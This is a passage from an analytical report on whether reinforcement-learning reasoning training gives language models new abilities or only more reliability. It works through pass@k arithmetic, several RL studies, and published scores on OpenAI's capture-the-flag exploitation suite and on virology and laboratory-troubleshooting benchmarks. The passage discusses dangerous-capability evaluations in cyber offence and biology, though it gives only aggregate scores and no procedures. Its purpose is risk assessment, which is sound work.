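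Some of what models learn in training also doesn't require longer inference. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compared an agent before and after reinforcement learning. In one scaffold, training slightly shortened the agent's runs and led it to use fewer general shell commands and more specialised tools. In another, the agent became better at recovering from failed commands and checking its own work, though recovery remained its weakest ability.

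### What repeated attempts should show

A model without reasoning training does not reason productively just because it is allowed a longer response, but a tester can give it more attempts. If reasoning training only makes existing ability more reliable, enough attempts should make up for the missing training.

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt before training and a higher probability q afterwards. With k independent attempts, the advantage of the trained model is

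gap(k) = (1 − p)^k − (1 − q)^k

If p is above zero, both terms and the gap between them shrink towards zero as k grows. If p is zero, the untrained model can never solve the problem, so the first term stays at 1 and the gap grows towards 100 points. Comparing the two models at very large k should therefore show whether training added a new ability or made the model more reliable.

But the gap does not start shrinking right away. The table extends the earlier example of a hard problem, where the success rate rises from 1% to 5%.

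| Attempts | Before training | After training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 4 |
| 12 | 11% | 46% | 35 |
| 40 | 33% | 87% | 54 |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 36 |
| 500 | 99% | 100% | 1 |

On an easier problem, where training raises the success rate per attempt from 30% to 60%, the gap is largest at two attempts and has halved by the fifth. Exploitation tests often allow about a dozen attempts at tasks that models rarely solve, so a gap that widens with more attempts on such a test is not evidence of new ability.

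### Curves that cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved almost every problem that the trained model solved.

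With so many attempts, a model may get the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning. They concluded that the trained models' abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did raise scores however many attempts the model was given.

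Greater reliability alone can't explain the crossing, because the formula above never gives a negative gap when q is higher than p. Training must also have made some problems harder for the model to solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics using GRPO.

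| Attempts | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 16.0% | 19.1% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% | 26.4% | 26.3% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the final difference there is two problems. On both tests the trained model's advantage disappears by the sixteenth attempt.

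Chen and colleagues attribute the falling score at 256 attempts to training on problems that the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem once in eight training attempts is almost certain to solve it within 256, since 1 − (7/8)^256 is practically 1. Further training on that problem can't improve the score at 256 attempts, but it still narrows the range of solutions that the model tries. The falling score does not prove that the model learned nothing new, because some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although the model lost a larger number that it had been able to solve before. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the score at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

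In a smaller experiment, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through training on GSM8K. The model's score rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt per problem and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. The paper takes the 94.5% starting score as proof that the model already had the knowledge. That reading is fair for most of the problems, but the share still unsolved after 256 attempts also fell by almost half. Greater reliability can explain that drop only if the model could already solve those problems, though very rarely, before training.

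### Whether training can create an ability

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result. ProRL, a method for much longer training, is often cited as a counterexample because it produced gains on letter puzzles that the base model had handled poorly. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training a ProRL model that had stopped improving after about 3,000 steps, and the model improved again when the number of attempts per problem was raised from 16 to 512. At least some of the apparent limits therefore came from how researchers had set up the training.

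Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner case in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for an old factory game, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a small Qwen model solved nothing in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress, because every attempt failed. The researchers then rewarded the model for the fraction of test cases each program passed, before going back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

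This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an ability the model did not have in usable form before. It also shows that the result depends heavily on the reward. A capture-the-flag task with a single flag offers no partial credit unless the developer adds some.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) suggests why experimental results conflict. The researchers pretrained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never raised the score at 128 attempts on problems in that range, but it did on longer problems, provided the training used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally. Transferring the skill to a different setting also required some earlier exposure to that setting. Reinforcement learning succeeded when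 the setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1%.

How rare a behavior can be and still be learned through reinforcement learning depends on the training budget. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained tiny models on a game in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed, and after two failures the player should switch to another tool. Whether a model learned to switch depended on the expected number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switched and won. With about 35 such groups, the model had a 50% chance of learning to switch, and with about 80 it had a 90% chance. When the pretraining games showed the switch in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions, no run learned it on the standard budget, but 15 of 20 runs learned it with four to eight times as much training.

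A developer can also help the model succeed on problems it would otherwise fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher scores at both 1 and 256 attempts in three model families. But its method adds guidance from a teacher on the hardest problems, so the new ability may come from the teacher, as in distillation.

Together, these experiments suggest that the finding of Yue and colleagues reflects fairly short training on familiar material rather than a limit on reinforcement learning. But the experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics and puzzles, so they can't show how much new ability the larger training runs behind commercial models produced.

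### Long tasks blur the distinction

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Because errors compound over a long chain of reasoning, a model that becomes more reliable at steps it already knows can complete chains it previously could not.

In a 32-step attack, using the reliability figures from earlier, a model with 80% reliability per step has about a 0.8% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts. At 92% reliability, the chance is about 51%. The less reliable model has the ability in principle, since p is above zero, but it would need roughly 875 attempts to have an even chance of one success. Most defenders, and an evaluator who allows ten attempts, would conclude that the more reliable model had gained a new ability.

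*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao et al., 2026) looked for this effect in an agent with a search tool. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the untrained model did slightly better with one attempt, scoring 36.3% to the trained model's 33.5%. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the untrained model solved 77. The researchers interpret the widening gap as evidence that training added new ability.

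That conclusion is too strong. The trained model solved five questions that the untrained one never did, and the untrained model solved one that the trained one never did. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. A model that solves a question 1% of the time will also fail all 64 attempts more often than not. The difference between reinforcement training and imitation is better supported. A third model, which learned by copying expert solutions to the same 200 training questions, solved only 73. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that this model did not, and this model solved only one that the reinforcement-trained model did not.

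### Where extra inference helps

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested nine commercial and open models on eight kinds of problem. Models with reasoning training generally did better, but the benefit varied by task and shrank as problems became harder. Longer answers were not always better. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reached nearly the same accuracy.

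The researchers also gave GPT-4o up to 256 attempts at each problem, a test missing from the Claude comparison, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On easy versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points, its score rose from 42% to 95%, close to o1's. On hard versions, the extra attempts made no significant difference. The results on easy problems are what we would expect if training only improved reliability. The results on hard problems are ambiguous, because 256 attempts would also fail to close the gap if GPT-4o's chance of success were tiny but not zero.

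Their results on GPQA are much weaker support for the prediction, because the questions have four options and random guessing would get at least one of five attempts right 76% of the time. GPT-4o averaged 48.1% and scored 74.2% when any of five attempts could count, only 3.5 points below the best reasoning model's average. On 3SAT, a logic problem that is much harder to guess, five attempts raised GPT-4o's score only from 13.0% to 35.1%, while o3-mini averaged 96.1%.

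All these multiple-attempt scores apply in practice only if there is a way to tell which answer is correct. A capture-the-flag task provides a way to check answers, so an attacker could substitute repeated attempts for some reasoning training. In laboratory troubleshooting, a novice with twenty proposed explanations for a failed experiment still has to test them at the bench to find the right one.

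## Exploitation tests: OpenAI models with and without reasoning training

Exploitation tests allow an unusually direct comparison between reasoning training and larger pretraining. OpenAI ran a suite of capture-the-flag tasks on most of the models it released from GPT-4o in 2024 to o3 in April 2025. GPT-4.5, one of those models, was the company's largest and had no reasoning training. On the hardest tasks it barely improved on GPT-4o, while a reasoning model whose results OpenAI published the same week solved almost half of them. But o1, an earlier reasoning model, had solved only 13% of those tasks, so most of the improvement came after OpenAI had introduced reasoning training.

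### The tasks and the scores

The GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) describes a suite of more than 100 publicly available tasks. An in-house expert judged whether each one needs high-school, collegiate or professional skills. Collegiate and professional tasks require at least two exploitation steps in sequence and more than copying a textbook example. The suite covers websites, cryptography, analysis of compiled programs, attacks on running programs, and miscellaneous tasks.

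The model works through a scaffold in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common security tools. GPT-4o had 10 attempts at each task, each with up to 30 rounds of tool use. o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini had 12 attempts of up to 60 rounds. For the later models, OpenAI ran 16 attempts and reported pass@12.

The GPT-4o scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), and the first o1-preview scores come from the *o1 system card* of September 2024. OpenAI published the remaining scores in its system cards for later releases. None of these models could browse the web during the test.

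| Model | Scores published | Reasoning training | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | No | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1-preview, first scoring | September 2024 | Yes | 43% | 0% | 7% |
| o1-preview, second scoring | December 2024 | Yes | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Yes | 61% | 21% | 21% |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Yes | 82% | 55% | 47% |
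| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 53% | 16% | 2% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | Yes | 80% | 55% | 41% |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 89% | 68% | 59% |

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025), OpenAI dropped the easiest level, the high-school tasks, because they were too easy to reveal anything about risk.

### GPT-4.5 as a test of larger pretraining

OpenAI described advancing its models in two ways, by teaching them to reason at length and by scaling up pretraining. GPT-4.5 was its next step in scaling up pretraining. After pretraining, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 much as it had trained GPT-4o, on examples to imitate and on human feedback. If larger pretraining caused the exploitation jump, GPT-4.5 should have scored about as well as the reasoning models of early 2025.

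GPT-4.5 matched o1 at the two lower levels, solving 53% and 16% of tasks against o1's 46% and 13%. At the professional level it solved 2% and o1 solved 13%. That difference may come from only a few tasks. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each level had, but if there were 60 professional tasks, GPT-4.5 solved about one and o1 about eight.

Deep research is a better comparison for GPT-4.5 because OpenAI published the two sets of results two days apart and described the tasks, scaffold and number of attempts in almost identical words. Deep research scored 29 points higher than GPT-4.5 at the high-school level, 39 points higher at the collegiate level and 45 points higher at the professional level.

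These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the jump larger pretraining could explain. The high-school score rose by 63 points from GPT-4o to deep research. GPT-4.5 achieved 34 of those points without reasoning training, which leaves 29, or 46% of the rise, for reasoning training and whatever else set deep research apart. The same calculation leaves 71% of the rise at the collegiate level and 98% at the professional level. Larger pretraining probably explains somewhat less of the rise on the easier tasks than this estimate suggests, since GPT-4.5 also took a more generous version of the test than GPT-4o. But the remainder can't all be attributed to reasoning training, because deep research had also learned to use tools.

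o3-mini makes the case against larger pretraining more strongly. OpenAI (2025) describes it as a faster model that is particularly good at coding, and it was almost certainly much smaller than GPT-4.5. On PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people, o3-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and GPT-4.5 answered 78%. Yet o3-mini scored higher at all three CTF levels, with 21% to GPT-4.5's 2% on professional tasks. The extra knowledge that GPT-4.5 gained from pretraining was evidently of little use in hard exploitation. Some of o3-mini's advantage may come from its emphasis on coding.

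Prior exposure to the solutions probably doesn't explain the reasoning models' lead. The tasks are public and many have published solutions, which should have favoured GPT-4.5 because its more extensive pretraining gave it more opportunity to learn them. Later reasoning models have also done well on tasks too new to have published solutions. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes GPT-5's entry in live competitions. In one of the year's hardest, it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors.

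Reasoning training may have indirectly influenced GPT-4.5. OpenAI trained the model partly on data derived from smaller models, which the company did not name. If any of those were reasoning models, GPT-4.5 may have learned some of their behavior, and the comparison would then understate what reasoning training contributed.

### Whether more attempts would close the gap

If reasoning training only improves reliability, GPT-4.5 should catch up with deep research given enough attempts. The published scores show how many attempts that would take, but they aren't enough to test the prediction.

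Suppose GPT-4.5 has the same chance p of solving each professional task on each attempt. A score of 2% within twelve attempts means that 1 − (1 − p)^12 = 0.02, so p is about 0.17%. To reach deep research's 47%, GPT-4.5 would then need

k = 12 × ln(0.53) / ln(0.98) ≈ 377 attempts

This is the most favourable assumption. If GPT-4.5's successes all came from one or two easy tasks, further attempts at those tasks would add nothing, and the model might never solve the others. So 377 is a minimum, although the 2% is uncertain because it rests on so few successes.

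Deep research solved a larger share of tasks in one attempt than GPT-4.5 did in twelve at every level, and about nine times as large a share at the professional level. Excluding attempts that relied on online hints, OpenAI found that deep research with browsing solved 59% of high-school tasks, 39% of collegiate tasks and 18% of professional tasks on a single attempt. Its rates without browsing were within the margin of error of these.

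These results do not prove that reasoning training gave deep research an ability that GPT-4.5 lacked. Deep research's lead on professional tasks grew from at most 18 points on a single attempt to 45 within twelve attempts, but greater reliability alone would produce the same pattern on hard tasks. Whether the gain is a new ability or greater reliability hardly matters to someone choosing between the two models, because a model that often succeeds on the first attempt is far more useful than one that needs hundreds of attempts per task.

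### A small first step and a larger second one

The early o1-preview results were much less impressive. In September 2024, a near-final version solved 27% of high-school tasks, none of the collegiate tasks and 2.5% of the professional ones. GPT-4o solved 19%, 0% and 1%, with half as many rounds of tool use and two fewer attempts. The final o1-preview did better but still solved no collegiate tasks.

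OpenAI did observe the changes in behaviour that reasoning training should produce. o1-preview and o1-mini were better than GPT-4o at dividing a task into parts and revising a plan that had failed. GPT-4o often started sensibly but failed to change its approach when it didn't work. According to OpenAI, weak planning and backtracking had long limited the use of AI in offensive security. However, these improvements had not yet led to many more solved tasks, and most of the solutions that o1-preview and o1-mini found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen.

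The largest rise came between o1 and deep research. In under three months, the score rose by 36 points on high-school tasks, 42 on collegiate tasks and 34 on professional tasks. Both models had reasoning training, so its presence can't explain the difference. Either OpenAI must have done much more of it, or something else must have changed.

The common-cause claim is strongest if the second rise came from more reinforcement learning. Deep research runs on an early version of o3, a later o-series model. If OpenAI trained it for longer or on a wider range of problems, the second rise could be a delayed result of the method introduced with o1. OpenAI does not say in these cards how much reinforcement learning either model received, so readers cannot use them to compare training effort with the gain in score.

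A newer base model is another possible explanation. OpenAI doesn't name the base model of o1, deep research, o3 or o4-mini, and outsiders cannot tell whether o1 and o3 share one. GPT-4.5 scored 2%, so a better base alone is unlikely to have raised the professional score to 47%. But a better base could still have helped a great deal by producing more successes for reinforcement learning to reward, and GPT-4.5 would not show that benefit because it had no reasoning training.

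Model size does not appear to be the main reason. o4-mini, which OpenAI counts as one of its smaller reasoning models, equalled deep research on collegiate tasks and came within six points of it on professional ones. According to OpenAI (2025), o4-mini averaged 34% and o3 averaged 29% on vulnerability discovery and exploitation challenges from Pattern Labs, an AI security company.

Training models to work as agents is the explanation with the most direct support. OpenAI attributed the improvement of o3 and o4-mini over earlier o-series models to "improved tool use and ability to make use of long rollouts", meaning long attempts with many actions. OpenAI had also trained deep research to search the web and run Python code, using reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Even after METR adapted its scaffold to o1, it judged that around 70% of the model's failures were probably spurious, often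 because o1 misused the tools. If o1 could already plan an attack but kept entering commands incorrectly, agent training would help it a lot even if its reasoning did not improve.

Whether agent training counts as reasoning training depends on the reward. Some of deep research's training tasks had known answers and fit the definition of reasoning training. Others were open-ended, and another model graded the answers against written criteria. OpenAI's explanation is therefore compatible with reinforcement learning as the main cause of the second rise. It is harder to reconcile with the narrower claim that learning to reason at length about self-contained problems was enough to cause that rise.

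Specialist security data could also have contributed to the earlier rise. In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model directly on high-school and collegiate CTFs, along with other CTFs outside its test sets, and the model still scored three points below o3. But o3 may have been trained on similar material, so the experiment doesn't show how much such data contributed.

### Changes in the test

Some of the differences in the table come from changes in how OpenAI tested the models. The clearest example is o1-preview, whose collegiate score rose from 0% to 25% and professional score from 7% to 16% between September and December 2024. OpenAI attributed this to an updated evaluation method and described the results as slightly different, which understates a 25-point rise on the collegiate tasks, where o1-preview and GPT-4o had tied in September. OpenAI did not publish a new score for GPT-4o under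 the December method, so comparing GPT-4o's 0% with o1-preview's 25% is misleading.

Other changes had more limited effects. Making twelve attempts instead of ten can raise a score by at most 7 points, because (1 − p)^10 − (1 − p)^12 never exceeds 0.07 for any per-attempt success rate p. The effect of the later move to 16 attempts is harder to determine. OpenAI says it recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", which might mean that one success in any of the 16 attempts was enough. In that case, the extra attempts gave later models an advantage of up to 11 points over models with twelve attempts.

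OpenAI also repaired a few broken tasks before testing o3-mini. These were less than 10% of the suite, so the repairs added less than 10 points to the overall score. If the repaired tasks were spread evenly over the three levels, the repairs and extra attempts together could explain at most about 21 of the 34 points between o1 and deep research on professional tasks. Neither change affects the comparison between GPT-4.5 and deep research. GPT-4o took a different test, with 172 tasks and no miscellaneous category.

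The version of o1 that OpenAI tested is a more serious problem. OpenAI called it near-final and blamed its low scores relative to o1-preview largely on weaker instruction-following. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the company ran these tests on "an earlier checkpoint that does not follow instructions as well", meaning a version of the model saved partway through training. Late changes can matter a lot, as o1-preview's high-school score rose from 27% to 43% between its near-final and final versions. The released o1 may therefore have been clearly ahead of GPT-4.5, and the rise from o1 to deep research may have been smaller than it appears in the table.

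OpenAI's summary also doesn't match the published scores. OpenAI wrote that deep research scored nearly three times as high as o1 on collegiate tasks without browsing, but deep research's published score of 55% is more than four times o1's 13%. OpenAI may have used a different o1 score, closer to 20%, for that comparison.

Finally, testers put more effort into drawing out some models' abilities than others'. OpenAI tuned the inference settings and tools by hand for a research-only version of deep research, but not for other models. The scores in the table are for the released version, so they don't reflect that advantage. OpenAI treats all its results as lower bounds because a better scaffold or longer attempts might raise any of them.

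### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the joint test of o1

OpenAI's early reasoning models looked less impressive in an outside test. Before o1's release, AISI and its US counterpart compared it with older models, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which worked well as an agent but had no extended reasoning.

The US institute used Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions. Every model had ten attempts at each task and up to 100 messages per attempt, with one tool call in each message. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported these results:

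| Model | Extended reasoning | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 21.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | No | 26.2% | 32.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | No | 29.8% | 35.0% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| o1 | Yes | 34.5% | 45.0% |

o1-preview did no better than the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet within ten attempts, and slightly worse on a single attempt. o1 came first, but its lead over Claude amounts to four tasks. o1 solved every task that any other model solved, so Claude had no successes of its own to set against those four. If each of the four could equally well have gone to either model, one model would have won all of them about one time in eight. The lead over GPT-4o is more convincing, because it consists of seven tasks, and a clean sweep of seven would happen only one time in 64.

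o1 solved three tasks that no other model solved, all of them involving cryptography. It solved one of these in all ten attempts, while the other four models failed in all 40 of their combined attempts. This looks more like a new ability than a gain in reliability. But o1-preview also had reasoning training and failed, so reasoning training alone did not make the task solvable. Cryptography is also the category closest to the mathematics problems that developers use for reasoning training. If early reasoning training helped mainly with cryptography, o1's lead on these tasks is weak evidence that such training helps with other kinds of exploitation.

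The UK institute tested the models on 47 tasks, 32 of which it had developed privately to reduce the risk that models had seen them in training. Claude scored higher than o1, but most of the differences were within the margin of error, so the two models seem about equally good. On tasks for someone with technical skills but no security experience, the October version of Claude solved 90% within ten attempts and o1 solved 79%. On apprentice-level tasks, Claude solved 46% and o1 36%, a difference of about one task out of 13. (One line of the technical report also gives 46% for o1, but the detailed results and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, by US AISI and UK AISI, both give 36%.)

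The institutes also tested an early version of o1 that made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output. They changed the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher. Similarly, o1 did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on METR's general agent tasks when both used a simple scaffold, but a scaffold adapted to o1 raised its score above Claude's. On Cybench, o1 also kept solving new tasks late in its attempts, after the other models had mostly stopped making progress, so a longer message limit might have widened its lead.

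Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that models did not need reasoning training to reach the exploitation scores of late 2024. Anthropic reached a similar level another way, perhaps through better training for coding and tool use. That training may have included rewards for code that passed its tests, which would make it close to reasoning training, although Claude did not learn to write long chains of reasoning. Claude's results don't show the same for the scores of 2025, because neither version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet took OpenAI's test. The only model without reasoning training that OpenAI tested alongside deep research solved 2% of the professional tasks.

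## Laboratory troubleshooting: reasoning, knowledge and images

Reasoning training explains the gains in laboratory troubleshooting less well than the gains in exploitation. GPT-4.5, which solved almost none of the professional exploitation tasks, nearly matched o1 on multiple-choice questions about virology experiments. Models had also outscored human experts on two sets of troubleshooting questions before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Reasoning training did raise scores, but it had a clear advantage over larger-scale pretraining only when the model had to write its own diagnosis.

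### The tests and their human baselines

OpenAI's system cards of late 2024 and early 2025 report four troubleshooting tests, two with multiple-choice questions and two that require short written answers.

One of the multiple-choice tests covers virology, with questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes SecureBio's method. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with a picture, and the model must identify the cause of the problem or the right next step. OpenAI used 350 questions, had the model choose one answer to each, and reported an average human score of 40%.

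The other multiple-choice test covers tacit knowledge, which people pick up from colleagues or by doing the work. OpenAI created it with the company Gryphon Scientific and never published it. The median expert scored 57%, the expert at the 80th percentile 63%, and the experts' consensus 80%.

Experts average 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, a published benchmark of 800 short-answer questions about 11 laboratory protocols. For the fourth test, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a set by the research organisation FutureHouse, and made them open-ended. Each question introduces a serious error into a commonly published protocol, describes the result and asks how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score was 54%, although OpenAI had given the consensus as 57%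 in the o1 system card.

### GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1

The text of these cards gives GPT-4o's results only as differences from other models' scores, so the GPT-4o column below is calculated from those differences. On virology, o1 scored 59%, 18 points above GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 scored 56%, 15 points above GPT-4o. Both put GPT-4o at 41%. The o1 figure for ProtocolQA is also calculated. GPT-4.5 scored 18%, 6 points below o1, which puts o1 at 24%.

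| Test | Answer | GPT-4o (derived) | GPT-4.5 | o1 | Share of o1's gain that GPT-4.5 also achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | One choice | 41% | 56% | 59% | Five sixths |
| BioLP-Bench | Short answer | About 20% | 29% | 33–34% | About two thirds |
| ProtocolQA | Short answer | 16% | 18% | 24% | A quarter |

GPT-4.5 and o1 are effectively tied on virology. Their scores differ by 3 points, and with 350 questions, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such scores by about 4. Safety training can have a larger effect than that. Deep research scored 62% before safety training and 55% after.

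On ProtocolQA, GPT-4.5 gained a quarter as much as o1, but that ratio is much less certain than it looks. o1's gain of 8 points amounts to about nine questions, and GPT-4.5's gain of 2 points to about two. Two more correct answers would have raised the ratio to nearly half. BioLP-Bench has many more questions, but they come from only 11 protocols, so a model's error about one protocol could make dozens of its answers wrong.

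These shares measure how much of o1's gain a developer could have achieved by scaling up pretraining instead, not how much reasoning training contributed to o1. If o1 and GPT-4o share a base model, which OpenAI has not confirmed, pretraining explains none of o1's 18-point gain on virology, and reasoning training may have produced most of it. GPT-4.5 gained 15 points on virology by scaling up pretraining. In professional exploitation, scaling up pretraining made little difference, since GPT-4.5 scored only one point higher than GPT-4o.

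OpenAI's risk ratings show the same difference. It rated GPT-4.5 low risk for cybersecurity and medium risk for chemical and biological threats, but rated deep research medium risk for both. GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model, so monitoring only reasoning models for dangerous biological knowledge would have missed it.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the reasoning models on both multiple-choice tests. On tacit knowledge it scored 72%, the same as deep research with web access. OpenAI found that without browsing, deep research scored 4 points lower, at 68%, slightly below GPT-4.5. Scores on this test also show little sign of a jump, since OpenAI had already reported 69% for GPT-4o, although that score used the consensus of ten answers and was probably higher than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single answer.

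GPT-4.5 fell behind on the short-answer tests. The clearest comparison is with o3-mini, the small reasoning model that also beat it on exploitation. On BioLP-Bench, GPT-4.5 scored 29%, while o3-mini exceeded the expert average of 38.4%. o3-mini's gain over GPT-4o was at least 18 points, about twice GPT-4.5's. GPT-4.5 also did worse on long-form questions about biological threats, which OpenAI graded against detailed rubrics. Before safety training, it scored below 20% on two of the five parts, while deep research scored above 20% on all five.

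The question format probably explains some of this. A multiple-choice question lists the correct diagnosis, and a model with broad knowledge may simply recognise it. To write an answer, the model must think of possible causes and check them against the described result, which is close to what reasoning training rewards. Lucky guesses don't explain the pattern, because the usual correction for guessing rescales all the scores on a test in the same way. After that correction, GPT-4.5 would still have achieved five sixths of o1's gain on virology.

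The subject matter also differs. ProtocolQA uses well-known procedures with serious errors planted in them, so careful checking may help more than rare knowledge. The virology questions are meant to be hard to answer from a web search. Four tests are too few to separate the effect of the format from that of the content.

Multiple-choice questions also depend on more than knowledge. o1-mini answered 7% of the factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, compared with GPT-4o's 38%, but it outperformed GPT-4o on the tacit-knowledge test. Either reasoning can make up for missing facts on that test, or o1-mini had more knowledge of laboratory work than its SimpleQA score suggests. The o1 models also beat GPT-4o by at least 11 points on 50 open-ended questions drawn from the working experience of virologists and molecular biologists. OpenAI gives no GPT-4.5 score for that set.

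### No second rise with deep research

Between o1 and deep research, troubleshooting scores rose less than exploitation scores, which gained 34 to 42 points. On ProtocolQA the score rose from 24% to 27% without browsing. On virology it fell from 59% to 55%, though the version of deep research without safety training scored 62%. On BioLP-Bench, deep research passed the expert average, which o1 had narrowly missed.

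If OpenAI achieved the exploitation rise through much more reinforcement learning, that training evidently helped less with laboratory tasks. This fits the view that training in tool use, or training concentrated on programming, caused much of the second exploitation rise. None of these four tests requires the model to operate a computer.

Browsing also made little difference, adding 1 point on ProtocolQA, 2 on BioLP-Bench and 4 on tacit knowledge. OpenAI says browsing helped on virology too, where the model found useful information but could not have found the answers, because SecureBio had kept the questions offline.

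### The Virology Capabilities Test

In 2025, SecureBio published results for its own version of the virology questions, the Virology Capabilities Test. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

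For the human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists only questions that matched their declared expertise, and they still averaged 22.1%. They scored low partly because SecureBio's format, which is stricter than OpenAI's, awards the point only when a model or person selects every correct statement.

The table combines scores from SecureBio and TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks results on this test. The last row comes from SecureBio's pre-release assessment of GPT-5.5.

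| Model | Date | Reasoning training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | No | 33.6% |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | 31% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Yes | 37.6% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | Yes | 37% |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | April 2026 | Yes | 52.0% |

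Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no extended reasoning, came within two points of o1 and outscored 75% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. The two models had been similarly close in the exploitation tests of late 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored higher than its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though TakeoverBench does not state whether 3.7 used extended reasoning. By April 2025, o3 was about 10 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and outscored 94% of the virologists.

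o1's lead over GPT-4.5 is 7 points here, compared with 3 points in OpenAI's one-choice version. It would be tempting to conclude that reasoning matters more when the format is stricter, but the arithmetic of the format could explain the difference. Suppose each question has five statements, the model judges each one independently, and it earns the point only if all five judgements are right. GPT-4.5's 28% would then mean that it judges 78% of statements correctly, because 0.78^5 is about 0.28 with rounding. o1's 35% would mean 81%, and o3's 43.8% would mean 85%. On this assumption, even the rise from the experts' 22.1% to GPT-5.5's 52% would require an improvement from 74% to only 88% per statement. As in a multi-step task, small improvements multiply.

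SecureBio attributes the models' success mainly to their training data. Its answer key reflects what several virologists agreed on, and SecureBio believes that consensus is scattered across the papers, patents and online forums in the training data, so a model can draw on more specialists than any one virologist could consult. GPT-4.5's 15-point gain on OpenAI's version of the test supports this explanation. Its low score on SecureBio's version fits less well, because GPT-4.5 is OpenAI's largest model and should have absorbed at least as much of the consensus as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Model size may matter less than what a developer puts into the training data and how it trains the model to use that knowledge.

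### When models passed the experts

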